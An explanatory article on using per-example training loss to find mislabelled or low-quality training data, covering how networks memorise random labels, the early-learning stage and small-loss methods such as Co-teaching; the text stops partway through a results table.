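# Per-example training loss as a signal of data quality, and where it fails when networks memorise wrong labels

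## What a training loss measures and what counts as a bad example

Per-example training loss is a neural network's error on one of its training examples, measured with the same function that training tries to reduce. In image classification, an example is a picture with a label such as "cat", and its loss is large when the network gives that label a low probability. Because training already computes this loss, many methods for cleaning or choosing training data use it to judge quality, taking a low loss as a sign of a sound example and a high loss as a sign of a wrong or useless one.

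Labels come from crowd workers, web pages and hand-written rules, all of which produce errors. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real-world data sets are wrong. Checking each label by hand is slow, so it would be very useful to find errors from the per-example loss, which training already computes. But a large network that trains for long enough also fits the wrong labels, so their loss becomes low, and correct examples that resemble few others can have a high loss for much of training.

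### Cross-entropy for a single example

For each input, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If p is the probability of the example's assigned label, the example's cross-entropy loss is −log p, where log is the natural logarithm. The assigned label is the one recorded in the data set, and the loss is computed from it even when it is wrong.

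The loss is 0.105 when the network gives the assigned label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.3 on every example, so a loss above 2.3 means the assigned label has a probability below 0.1. The loss cannot go below zero and has no upper limit.

If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the network may give "dog" a probability of 0.01 early in training, which makes the loss 4.6. If the network later fits the label and gives it a probability of 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01, even though the label is still wrong. That is a tenth of the loss of a correctly labelled example with p = 0.9.

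The network can fit the label because it is overparameterised, meaning it has far more weights (the numbers that training adjusts) than it needs to fit its training set. A network with ten million weights and 50,000 training images has 200 weights per image. Many different settings of the weights can therefore bring the loss of every training example close to zero, whatever the labels, and these settings can differ a good deal in what they predict for new images. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) prove that under some conditions the best classifier for unlimited noisy data is also the correct one, but they note that training on a finite set may not reach it, because the network can memorise the set.

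The loss also affects how strongly an example changes the weights. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. For one example, that gradient is a sum over the classes of each logit's gradient multiplied by the class's probability, except that the assigned label, with probability p, has the multiplier p − 1. The other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the whole sum has a factor of 1 − p. *Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) gives this result for logistic regression, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives it for the weights of any network with a softmax output. For the cat labelled "dog", the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as the network fits the label. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so its size also fails to identify wrong labels that the network has memorised.

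### In-sample and out-of-sample loss

The losses discussed here are measured on examples that the network also trains on, which Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) call in-sample scoring in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. In-sample scoring needs only one training run, but it relies on early learning, the stage in which the network fits patterns shared by many examples before it fits most wrong labels.

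The alternative is the out-of-sample loss, the loss of an example under a model that did not train on it. The usual method is cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, five parts, trains five networks that each leave out one part, and scores every example with the network that left it out. A network that did not train on the mislabelled cat photograph cannot have memorised the label "dog", so the loss can stay near 4.6 however long training lasts. A variant trains many models on random subsets and averages each example's loss over the models whose subset omitted it.

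Out-of-sample loss requires several training runs, and it can still miss wrong labels because the other parts of the data contain them too. If many cats of the same breed are labelled "dog", the network learns that pattern from the ones it trains on, and a held-out cat with the same wrong label gets a low loss. The opposite error also happens. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* that a held-out set contains few examples near an unusual input, so a model trained on that set will tend to have a high loss there even if the label is right.

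Comparing training with and without an example also gives a definition of memorisation, which *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), attributes to Vitaly Feldman. An example's memorisation score is the probability that the trained network predicts its label when the example is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is not. If 98% of networks trained with the cat photograph labelled "dog" answer "dog" for it, and 3% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.95. A typical dog photograph scores near zero, because the network can learn its label from the other dog photographs. Wei and colleagues complain that many papers use "memorisation" as a synonym for fitting. The difference matters here because a low in-sample loss shows that the network has fitted a label, but not whether it needed to memorise it.

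### What can be wrong with an example

People use "low quality" to mean more than wrong labels. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) separates three kinds of hard example. A mislabelled example has an ordinary input with the wrong label. An outlier has an input that the data source would not normally produce, such as a pixelated image or, at the extreme, a photograph of a dog in a collection of handwritten digits. An atypical example is rare but valid, such as a familiar object seen from an unusual angle.

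Corrupted inputs are a type of outlier. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, make them by shuffling an image's pixels or replacing the image with random noise, so that a person can no longer name the class. The recorded label may still be the original, correct one. With ten equally common classes, a network that has not memorised the image can do little better than p = 0.1, which gives a loss of about 2.3.

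An ambiguous example has no single right label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) collects at least 11 annotations for each marked object and counts an object as ambiguous when two or more classes tie for the largest share of the votes. Fewer than 1% of the objects meet this strict standard. In several classes the ambiguity comes from the image itself, so more careful annotation would not remove it. If two classes are equally plausible, the best a network can do without memorising is to give each a probability of 0.5, and the loss is then 0.69 whichever label the data set holds.

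A redundant example is sound, but the network has already learnt everything useful in it. Mindermann and colleagues find such examples mostly in object classes that are over-represented in web data. Whether they count as low quality depends on the purpose. They are not worth training on when computing time is short, but are harmless otherwise.

These definitions imply a rough pattern of losses for each kind:

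| Kind of example | Loss early in training | Loss after the network has fitted every label | Out-of-sample loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | low | low | low |
| Mislabelled | high | low | high, unless similar examples carry the same wrong label |
| Corrupted input | high | low | high |
| Ambiguous | middling | low | middling |
| Atypical | high | low | often high |

Redundancy is the only property that a loss can detect directly, and only before the network has fitted its wrong labels, because mislabelled examples then look just as redundant. A high loss, early in training or out of sample, has several possible explanations, and they call for opposite treatment. Seedat and colleagues would consider filtering outliers from the data set, whereas atypical examples may be a reason to collect more like them. *Loss Knows Best* (2026), which uses losses to look for annotation errors in video,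 therefore treats a high loss as a reason for a person to inspect a frame, not as proof that the annotation is wrong.

### Kinds of label noise

How well a loss can pick out wrong labels depends on how they arose. The standard description is the transition matrix T, whose entry T(i, j) is the chance that an example of true class i carries label j. Each row adds up to 1. The diagonal holds the chances of a correct label, and the noise rate is the share of all training examples whose label is wrong. Here is a matrix for three classes:

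| True class | labelled cat | labelled dog | labelled fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| dog | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| fish | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

This noise is asymmetric because cats are mostly mislabelled as "dog" and seldom as "fish". Symmetric noise at the same 30% rate would make every off-diagonal entry 0.15. In general, symmetric noise at rate ε over K classes puts 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε/(K − 1) everywhere else. Pair noise is the extreme asymmetric case, in which all the wrong labels of a class go to one other class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives an example of how asymmetric noise arises: annotators may mistake low-resolution trucks for automobiles.

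People using the data set see the labels but not the true classes, so the relevant proportions are those within each column of the matrix. With 1,000 examples of each class, the table above has 1,130 examples labelled "dog", of which 700 (62%) are dogs. Of the 740 labelled "fish", 95% are fish. The same 30% noise rate in every class can therefore leave some labels far more reliable than others.

The share of labels randomised can exceed the share that are wrong, because some experimenters, such as Hu and colleagues, draw the replacement label from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, randomising 25% of the labels this way makes only 22.5% of all labels wrong.

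With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the input as well as its class, so a single matrix no longer describes it. Suppose half of all cat photographs are blurred, and annotators mislabel 50% of the blurred ones and 10% of the sharp ones. The average is still 30%, and the cat row of the table could stay the same. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) use other names, which are easy to misread: noise "completely at random" depends on neither the input nor the class, noise "at random" depends only on the class, and noise "not at random" depends on both. They put an annotator's random slips in the first group and images that people find hard to classify in the last, which they expect to be harder to fix. In the cat example, one reason is that most of the errors fall on blurred photographs, which would have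 a high loss even with correct labels.

### Separation AUC

Researchers, including Li and colleagues, commonly use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to judge how well a score such as the loss distinguishes mislabelled examples from clean ones. The curve plots the share of mislabelled examples caught against the share of clean examples wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area, or separation AUC, is the chance that a random mislabelled example scores as more suspect than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

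If four clean examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, and two mislabelled examples have losses of 1.5 and 3.0, there are eight pairs of one mislabelled and one clean example. The loss of 3.0 is higher than all four clean losses, and 1.5 is higher than three of them. The mislabelled example therefore has the higher loss in 7 of the 8 pairs, so the AUC is 0.875.

AUC depends only on the order of the losses, so it can be compared between networks whose losses differ in size. It also does not depend on the noise rate, which is convenient for research but misleading for anyone about to delete data. In the example, flagging every loss above 1.0 picks three examples, two of them mislabelled. If each clean example appeared ten times, the AUC would still be 0.875, but the same threshold would flag ten clean examples along with the two mislabelled ones, so five in six deletions would be mistakes.

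### Two opposite uses of a high loss

People who train networks have drawn opposite conclusions from a high loss. One is to delay training on the example. In *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (2010), Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed training on an example only if its loss is below a threshold, 1/K, and lowering K after each round until every example is included. They divided K by 1.3 each time. If the six losses above stayed fixed and K started at 1, three clean examples would enter in the first round, the mislabelled example with loss 1.5 in the third, the clean example with loss 2.0 in the fourth, and the last mislabelled example in the sixth. In practice the losses change because each round refits the model.

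Self-paced learning changes the order in which examples enter training but eventually uses them all. Kumar and colleagues designed it for models with hidden quantities, not for wrong labels. One such quantity is the position of a car in a photograph labelled only "car". Fitting all the examples at once tends to give a poor solution for these models. They also insisted that a set of examples is easy if one model can fit all of it well, and that no single example is easy by itself. Small-loss selection, which treats the examples with the lowest loss as clean, also favours low loss, but it does not guarantee that every example is eventually used, and it drops the caution about judging single examples.

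The opposite approach is to train on high-loss examples more often, which is called hard-example sampling or hard-example mining. Because of the factor 1 − p, an example with p = 0.99 barely changes the weights, so the computing time used on it is mostly wasted. Chang and colleagues report that preferring easy examples tends to help when the data contain many wrong labels or outliers, and preferring hard examples tends to help when the data are cleaner. They add that the person training the network often does not know which situation applies.

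Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, describe the two practices as contradictory and trace each to a different defect in the data. When labels are wrong, a low loss suggests a clean example. When some classes are rare, as emergency vehicles are in driving data, a high loss suggests a member of a rare class, which the network needs to see more often. A data set can easily have both defects, and then neither rule is reliable. Ren and colleagues argue that the problem has no definite answer until someone specifies what unbiased data would look like. They use a small validation set with trusted labels and balanced classes to decide how much weight each training example gets. They consider such sets fairly common, but Li and colleagues, who consider a buyer or regulator checking somebody else's trained model, think clean labels are often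 missing.

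## Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how well ordinary training can fit wrong labels. They gave every training image a random label and trained standard image classifiers with the same settings they used with the true labels. Training did not stall or slow down substantially, although they had expected it to because the labels had no connection with the images.

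### The randomisation test

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as cats, ships and frogs. Two of the networks, a small version of Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, which means that they scan an image with small filters. The other two are multilayer perceptrons, which connect every pixel to every unit of the first layer. These are the results without regularisation, the general name for measures that discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely:

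| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (small) | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Training on random labels did not help the networks classify new images, since guessing among ten classes also gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and they think doing so would probably have brought training accuracy to 100%.

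Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The loss was slow to start falling, then fell quickly. Each image kept the same random label throughout training, so the network could learn it by repetition.

Real data sets rarely have all their labels wrong, so the partly corrupted versions matter more here. Each image received a random label with probability p, for values of p between 0 and 1. For every p, the trained networks gave all the CIFAR-10 training images their assigned labels, even at p = 0.5, where about 45% of the labels are wrong. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased.

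When a network can fit random labels, its final training loss is close to useless for finding label errors. AlexNet and the perceptrons brought their training loss on random labels to zero, so a wrong label can end up with a loss as low as that of a right one. The average loss over a whole data set has the same weakness. Inception fitted true and random labels equally well, but classified 86% of new images correctly after training on the true labels and 10% after training on the random ones. Researchers still dispute why a network that fits its training data perfectly can classify new images correctly at all. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, observe that many explanations appeal to a preference for simple solutions, and object that no theorem links this kind of simplicity to success on new data.

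The number of weights helps explain why the networks can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line and adds one unit per input. Each unit switches on just before its own input and stays on for all the later ones. The first input activates only the first unit, whose weight produces the first label. The second input activates the first two units, and the second unit's weight makes up the remaining difference from the second label. The same step repeats for each later input. For 50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million.

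Another variant of the experiment replaced the images with random pixels. The networks began to fit these sooner than real images with random labels. The suggested reason is that real images of one class resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them different labels. This resemblance also determines the order in which a network fits its data.

### Easy and hard examples

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks fit real data in the same way as random data. They trained a multilayer perceptron for one epoch 100 times, each time with new starting weights and a new order of examples, and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If it memorised every example separately, all of them should be about equally hard and the counts should differ only by chance. For instance, an example with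 a 50% chance of being classified correctly would usually be classified correctly in 40 to 60 of the 100 runs.

When random pixels replaced the images, the number of runs in which the network got each example right looked like chance. With real data, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong across runs. Real images with random labels were much closer to equally difficult than real images with their true labels, but the counts still varied more than chance would explain, which suggests that the network found some shared patterns there too. After one epoch, then, the loss of a real example depends largely on how well it fits patterns common in the data.

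Another measure, loss-sensitivity, estimates how much a single example affects the rest of training. Each image the network trains on changes the weights a little, so the average loss after t updates, L_t, depends on the pixels of all the earlier images. Arpit and colleagues computed the gradient of L_t with respect to the pixels of one image, added up the absolute values, and averaged the sums over t. For 1,000 shrunken images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, only some images had a high sensitivity, while for random data nearly all did. This may be because a network can learn a shared pattern from many examples, so no single one matters much, but can memorise an example only by training on that example. The network had only two layers of 16 units, so this result is weaker evidence about large networks than the other results.

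The critical sample ratio measures how complicated the network's decisions are. An image is critical if a change of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change the predicted class. The ratio is the share of critical images in a validation set, which is high when the boundaries between classes run close to many images. It rose during training and was higher for random data than for real data. With 20% to 80% random labels, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell while the ratio climbed steeply. The network apparently first learnt boundaries that suit most images, then bent them around single images with wrong labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces small-loss selection to this finding.

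### Why shared patterns come first

Suppose a ten-class data set contains 100 cat photographs, of which 60 are labelled "cat" and 40 are mislabelled evenly across the other nine classes, or about 4.4 per class. All 100 share some features, such as pointed ears. During training, 60 examples push the network to associate those features with "cat", while only about 4 push it to associate them with any one of the other classes.

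An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient from each photograph pushes the score of its assigned class up by 0.9 and the score of every other class down by 0.1. Because the 100 photographs share features, these pushes add up to 60 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1 = 50 for "cat" and 4.4 × 0.9 − 95.6 × 0.1 ≈ −5.6 for "dog". The network therefore raises the score for "cat" on every photograph with pointed ears, including the 40 with other labels. It starts to predict the true class of the mislabelled cats, and the loss on their assigned labels goes up.

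The gradient on the shared features fades when the predicted probabilities match the proportions of the labels, which are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.044 for each other class. At that point, a cat labelled "cat" has a loss of 0.51 and a mislabelled cat has a loss of 3.1.

To reduce the loss further, the network has to use features that distinguish individual photographs, such as a particular pattern of shadows. The multiplier 1 − p is now 0.4 for each clean example and 0.956 for each mislabelled one. The 60 clean photographs contribute 24 to the gradient in total, and the 40 mislabelled ones contribute 38. The mislabelled photographs now contribute more despite being the minority, and the network begins to memorise their labels. Memorisation is slow because what the network learns about one photograph's shadows does not help it with the next photograph.

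Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested noise of exactly this kind. They trained a perceptron with 670,000 weights on MNIST for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise rate:

| Noise rate | Mislabelled images predicted as their true class, epoch 5 | Mislabelled images memorised, epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
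|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and the network had memorised half of the wrong labels by epochs 18 to 23. Even with 80% noise, 20 of every 100 cats are labelled "cat", against 8.9 for each other class, so the network should still favour the true class, and it did. When every label was wrong, no cats were labelled "cat" and about 11 were given each other label. Test accuracy then fell to 0.5%, far below guessing, because the network had learnt which class each image did not belong to. The argument depends on the wrong labels being spread across classes. If 40 of every 100 cats were mislabelled and all 40 were labelled "dog", the shared features would pull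 towards "dog" nearly as strongly as towards "cat".

*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar result for deep networks near the start of training. It splits the gradient into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not. The label-independent part starts close to zero because the untrained network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities. In the last layer, the label-dependent part is the average deviation of each unit's activation from its mean, taken over the images with a given label. Correctly labelled images tend to activate the same units, so their contributions add up, while randomly labelled images activate unrelated units and their contributions cancel out. This matched measurements on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, where the label-dependent gradient early in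 training was much larger for correctly labelled images than for images with shuffled labels.

They also used CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, to study where in the network memorisation happens. After the network had fitted the shuffled labels, its early layers still grouped the mislabelled images by their true class, and only the last few layers grouped them by the wrong labels. Resetting the weights of the last convolutional layer to their values from an earlier epoch restored more than 90% of the network's best test accuracy. Wei and colleagues describe a related phenomenon, benign memorisation, in which a network trained on random labels with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of each image) can fit every label and still develop internal features that sort images by true class better than they did before training. A network with low loss on wrong labels may therefore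 still separate the true classes in its internal features, even though its outputs no longer do.

### What theory guarantees

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, assume that the inputs fall into K clusters, each with one true label, and that at most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and different labels are at least δ apart. The network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error. If ρ is at most δ/8 and the clusters are tight and distinct enough, then with high probability, after a number of steps at most of order K, the network's output is closest to the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

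The limit on ρ, the fraction of wrong labels, is 25% for two classes, which can be 2 apart, but less than 3% for ten classes, which can be at most 2/9 apart. Networks tolerate far more noise in practice. In one of the paper's experiments, a four-layer network trained on MNIST with half of the labels corrupted predicted the true class of almost every training image when training stopped early.

The proof depends on how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A few directions of change have a large effect, and these move the outputs of whole clusters of inputs together. Most directions have little effect, including those that separate neighbouring inputs. The network can fit the true labels using only the first kind, but to fit a wrong label it must give two nearly identical inputs different outputs. If the inputs are a distance ε apart and their labels differ by δ, the weights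 must move at least a distance of order δ/ε from their starting point. Li and colleagues tested a network with about 270,000 weights on only the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10, and found that just 10 to 20 directions had more than a tenth of the effect of the strongest one. They also plotted the cross-entropy loss of individual CIFAR-10 images after training with early stopping. At 30% random labels the clean and corrupted images formed nearly separate groups, and at 50% the groups began to overlap.

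The same order appears without any hidden layers. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, study a linear classifier for two classes whose inputs form round clouds, or Gaussians, centred on v and −v. With probability Δ, a coin toss replaces the label, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. The number of input dimensions is slightly smaller than the number of examples, between 1 − Δ/2 and 1 times as large, and both grow without limit. The spread of the clouds per dimension must be below a constant that depends on Δ. Under these conditions they prove, with probability approaching 1, that:

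- the gradient at first points roughly towards v, so accuracy on the mislabelled examples improves;
- during this stage the clean examples' multipliers in the gradient shrink while those of the mislabelled examples grow;
- if training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

High dimension makes the last step possible. The clouds are much wider than the distance between their centres, so the classifier has enough directions at right angles to v to fit each wrong label separately. Neither proof covers the whole training of a deep network with cross-entropy loss, where the evidence is still experimental.

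### Where the order weakens

Early learning needs shared patterns that the network can find quickly. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, with some of the answers wrong. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly before the right ones. Networks reach 100% training accuracy on this task long before they can solve new problems, so they probably begin by memorising the right answers too. If so, there is no early stage in which a low loss indicates a correctly labelled example.

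Liu and Lu attribute the head start to full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole data set. When few labels are wrong, the gradient can reduce the loss more per wrong example than per right one. Training usually uses small batches, which contain different wrong labels each time, so the effect weakens or disappears. Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST at 5% noise. After one update, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones. After two updates, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the right ones.

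The MNIST figures have a simpler explanation, though. If wrong labels are spread evenly over nine classes, a network that has memorised nothing will match about a ninth of them when it misses the true class. This gives (100 − 2.86)/9 = 10.8% after the first update, almost exactly the reported figure, and 6.0% after the second. After one update the network was very bad at recognising digits but had hardly begun to fit the wrong labels. The arithmetic result is the more serious limit.

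Language models can learn ordinary addition before they memorise wrong answers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on addition problems, some with wrong sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 the models gave the true answer, here 5485, to nearly 100% of the problems whose training answers were wrong. They started to memorise the wrong answers only after that. By the end they reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers and still solved nearly all of the clean and unseen problems correctly. Ordinary addition follows the same rules for each digit, so models may find those patterns sooner than they find the rule for remainders.

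### Slowing memorisation down

Memorisation takes more steps and larger weight changes than learning shared patterns, so restraining the network should hinder memorisation more. Arpit and colleagues tested this with several regularisers at many strengths. They trained separate networks on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, then compared the validation accuracy of the first group with the training accuracy of the second. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step, worked best. It considerably reduced the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds images altered slightly to cause misclassification.

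Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical about regularisation. With dropout and weight decay, which penalises large weights, their ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, compared with 95.20% without either. On CIFAR-10, weight decay kept AlexNet from fitting random labels but did not stop Inception or the perceptrons. The two sets of results are compatible because Arpit and colleagues tried dropout rates as high as 0.9 and mainly argue that regularisation slows memorisation. It is safer to assume that regularisation at ordinary strengths delays the fall in loss on wrong labels than that it prevents it.

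Adding label noise on purpose can also limit memorisation. Networks could memorise the wrong labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments because those labels stayed the same from epoch to epoch. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses training that keeps flipping labels at random. At first the network learns the useful signal and memorises noise, both at an exponential rate. Later the random flips keep the memorisation within a fixed range, while the learned signal continues to grow until it dominates.

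Liu and colleagues designed their regulariser to preserve what the network learns early in training. For each example they keep a target t, a running average of the network's past output probabilities, and add λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩) to the loss, where p is the current vector of probabilities and ⟨p, t⟩ is the dot product of p and t. Suppose a cat labelled "dog" has a target of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If the network's output still matches the target, the cross-entropy is 2.30 and the extra term is −1.71λ. If the network memorises "dog" with a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy is 0.01 and the extra term is only −0.11λ. For any λ above about 1.4, the total loss is therefore lower when the network does not memorise the label. On CIFAR-10, the regulariser raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% symmetric noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% noise. It should also keep the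 cross-entropy of wrong labels high, so that the per-example loss stays informative for longer.

There is less evidence for pretrained networks. Liu and colleagues applied their method to a network pretrained on ImageNet, using Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs of which an estimated 38.5% are wrongly labelled. Test accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 69.1% for plain cross-entropy in earlier work. This suggests that memorisation harms pretrained networks too, but test accuracy does not show which labels the network fitted first. A pretrained network already has features that group similar images, so early learning may well be faster, and the period when the loss is useful may end within the first epochs.

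## Treating low-loss examples as clean

Small-loss selection, which trains a network only on the examples with the lowest losses, relies on early learning to keep most wrong labels out of that group. Anyone using it has to decide how many examples to keep and deal with the feedback loop that arises because the network learns from the data it picks.

### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, proposed training two networks at once, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each batch of training examples goes through three steps:

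1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Each network picks the examples with the lowest losses, up to a share R of the batch.
3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the other one picked.

R starts near 1 and shrinks. In epoch T it is 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1), where τ is the share of each batch that the networks eventually drop. Han and colleagues set τ to the noise rate. With 45% noise and batches of 128, each network passes on about 99 examples in epoch 5 and about 70 from epoch 10 onwards. The networks can safely train on nearly everything at first because they have not yet started to memorise wrong labels. Ramps of 5, 10 and 15 epochs gave almost the same accuracy on MNIST.

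They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, using a nine-layer convolutional network. They trained it for 200 epochs, five times per setting, and averaged the test accuracy of the last ten epochs:

| Noise | Plain training | Transition-matrix correction | One network picking its own low-loss examples | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
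| 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45% pair | 49.5% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

The correction method estimates the transition matrix and uses it to adjust the network's predictions. It did best at 20% noise, perhaps because Co-teaching discards a fifth of the data, but it failed completely on pair noise, where its estimate of the matrix was presumably poor.

Co-teaching needs the noise rate because losses only rank the examples. The ranking shows which labels look worst, but not how many of them are wrong. Han and colleagues supplied the true rate, which nobody knows for a real data set, and then tested what happens on MNIST when τ differs from it:

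| Share dropped, as a multiple of the noise rate | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 45% pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.9% | 75.9% | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | 96.3% | 82.0% | 77.9% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| 1.25 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 79.4% | 69.5% |

Dropping a share of examples equal to the true noise rate never gave the best results. If the networks keep exactly as many examples as there are clean ones, they keep a mislabelled example for every clean one they drop because of its high loss, so it helps to drop a few more. But dropping too many leaves too little data to train on. With heavy noise, a drop rate only slightly different from the best one performs very badly.

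*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) reports that the fixed schedule worked poorly when the noise rate was unknown. The paper instead sets the share of each batch to drop based on the number of examples on which the two networks disagree, up to a maximum of 50%. This removes the need to guess the noise rate, but it assumes that disagreement tracks that rate, and two networks that have both memorised a wrong label agree about it.

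### Confirmation bias

The second network is there to prevent confirmation bias, in which a network's early mistakes affect which examples it trains on later. Suppose a single network gives a cat photograph labelled "dog" a fairly low loss by chance and keeps it. Training on the photograph lowers its loss further, so the network is even more likely to keep it in the next epoch. The network also drops a clean photograph that starts with a high loss, and because it never trains on that photograph, the loss stays high. After a few epochs the losses seem to support the selection only because the selection produced them.

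When two networks exchange their picks, a network's mistake takes longer to affect its own training. If network f wrongly picks the cat photograph, g trains on it, and f is affected only if g then picks it too. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking each other's exam papers. It works as long as the networks make different mistakes, and in Co-teaching only the random starting weights make them differ. The exchange does not require the small-loss rule. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) kept the exchange but used a different selection rule, and got higher accuracy on a food data set in all four noise settings tested.

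Co-teaching's two networks cannot correct a mistake they share. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained small classifiers on top of large pretrained image networks whose weights they kept fixed. Their main data set had 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnoses, and the most common diagnosis had 54 times as many images as the rarest. With 40% asymmetric noise, Co-teaching classified 68.1% of the images correctly but recognised none of the images from three rare diagnoses, one of them a cancer. Its average accuracy per class was 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for plain training. Images of rare classes had higher losses, so both networks dropped them and never learnt those classes.

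Neither the noise nor the imbalance was enough on its own to cause this. On blood-cell images with much more balanced classes, Co-teaching reached 94.1% under the same kind and rate of noise, while plain training reached 82.3%. On the skin images with 40% symmetric noise, Co-teaching also beat plain training, 50.5% to 45.4%.

One remedy is to rank the losses within each class and drop a different share from each. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, did this for telescope images, where a classifier has to tell real events such as supernovae from image artefacts. They inserted artificial supernovae into the images and labelled them "real", and labelled everything the telescope had detected "bogus", although some of those detections were real. Nearly all the wrong labels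 were therefore in one class. They then deliberately moved more artificial supernovae into the "bogus" class and measured accuracy on 4,820 detections from a hand-checked set:

| Wrong labels added to the "bogus" class | Plain training | Co-teaching | Co-teaching with a rate per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 15% | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| 25% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
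| 35% | 81.2% | 83.1% | 87.1% |

Separate rates clearly helped only at 35%. The two classes were about equally large, so the ordinary version had no rare class to lose.

### A beta mixture on the losses

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, estimate how many labels are wrong from the losses themselves. Their baseline shows what there is to gain. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with the ordinary loss and recorded its accuracy on correctly labelled images:

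| Share of labels randomised | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
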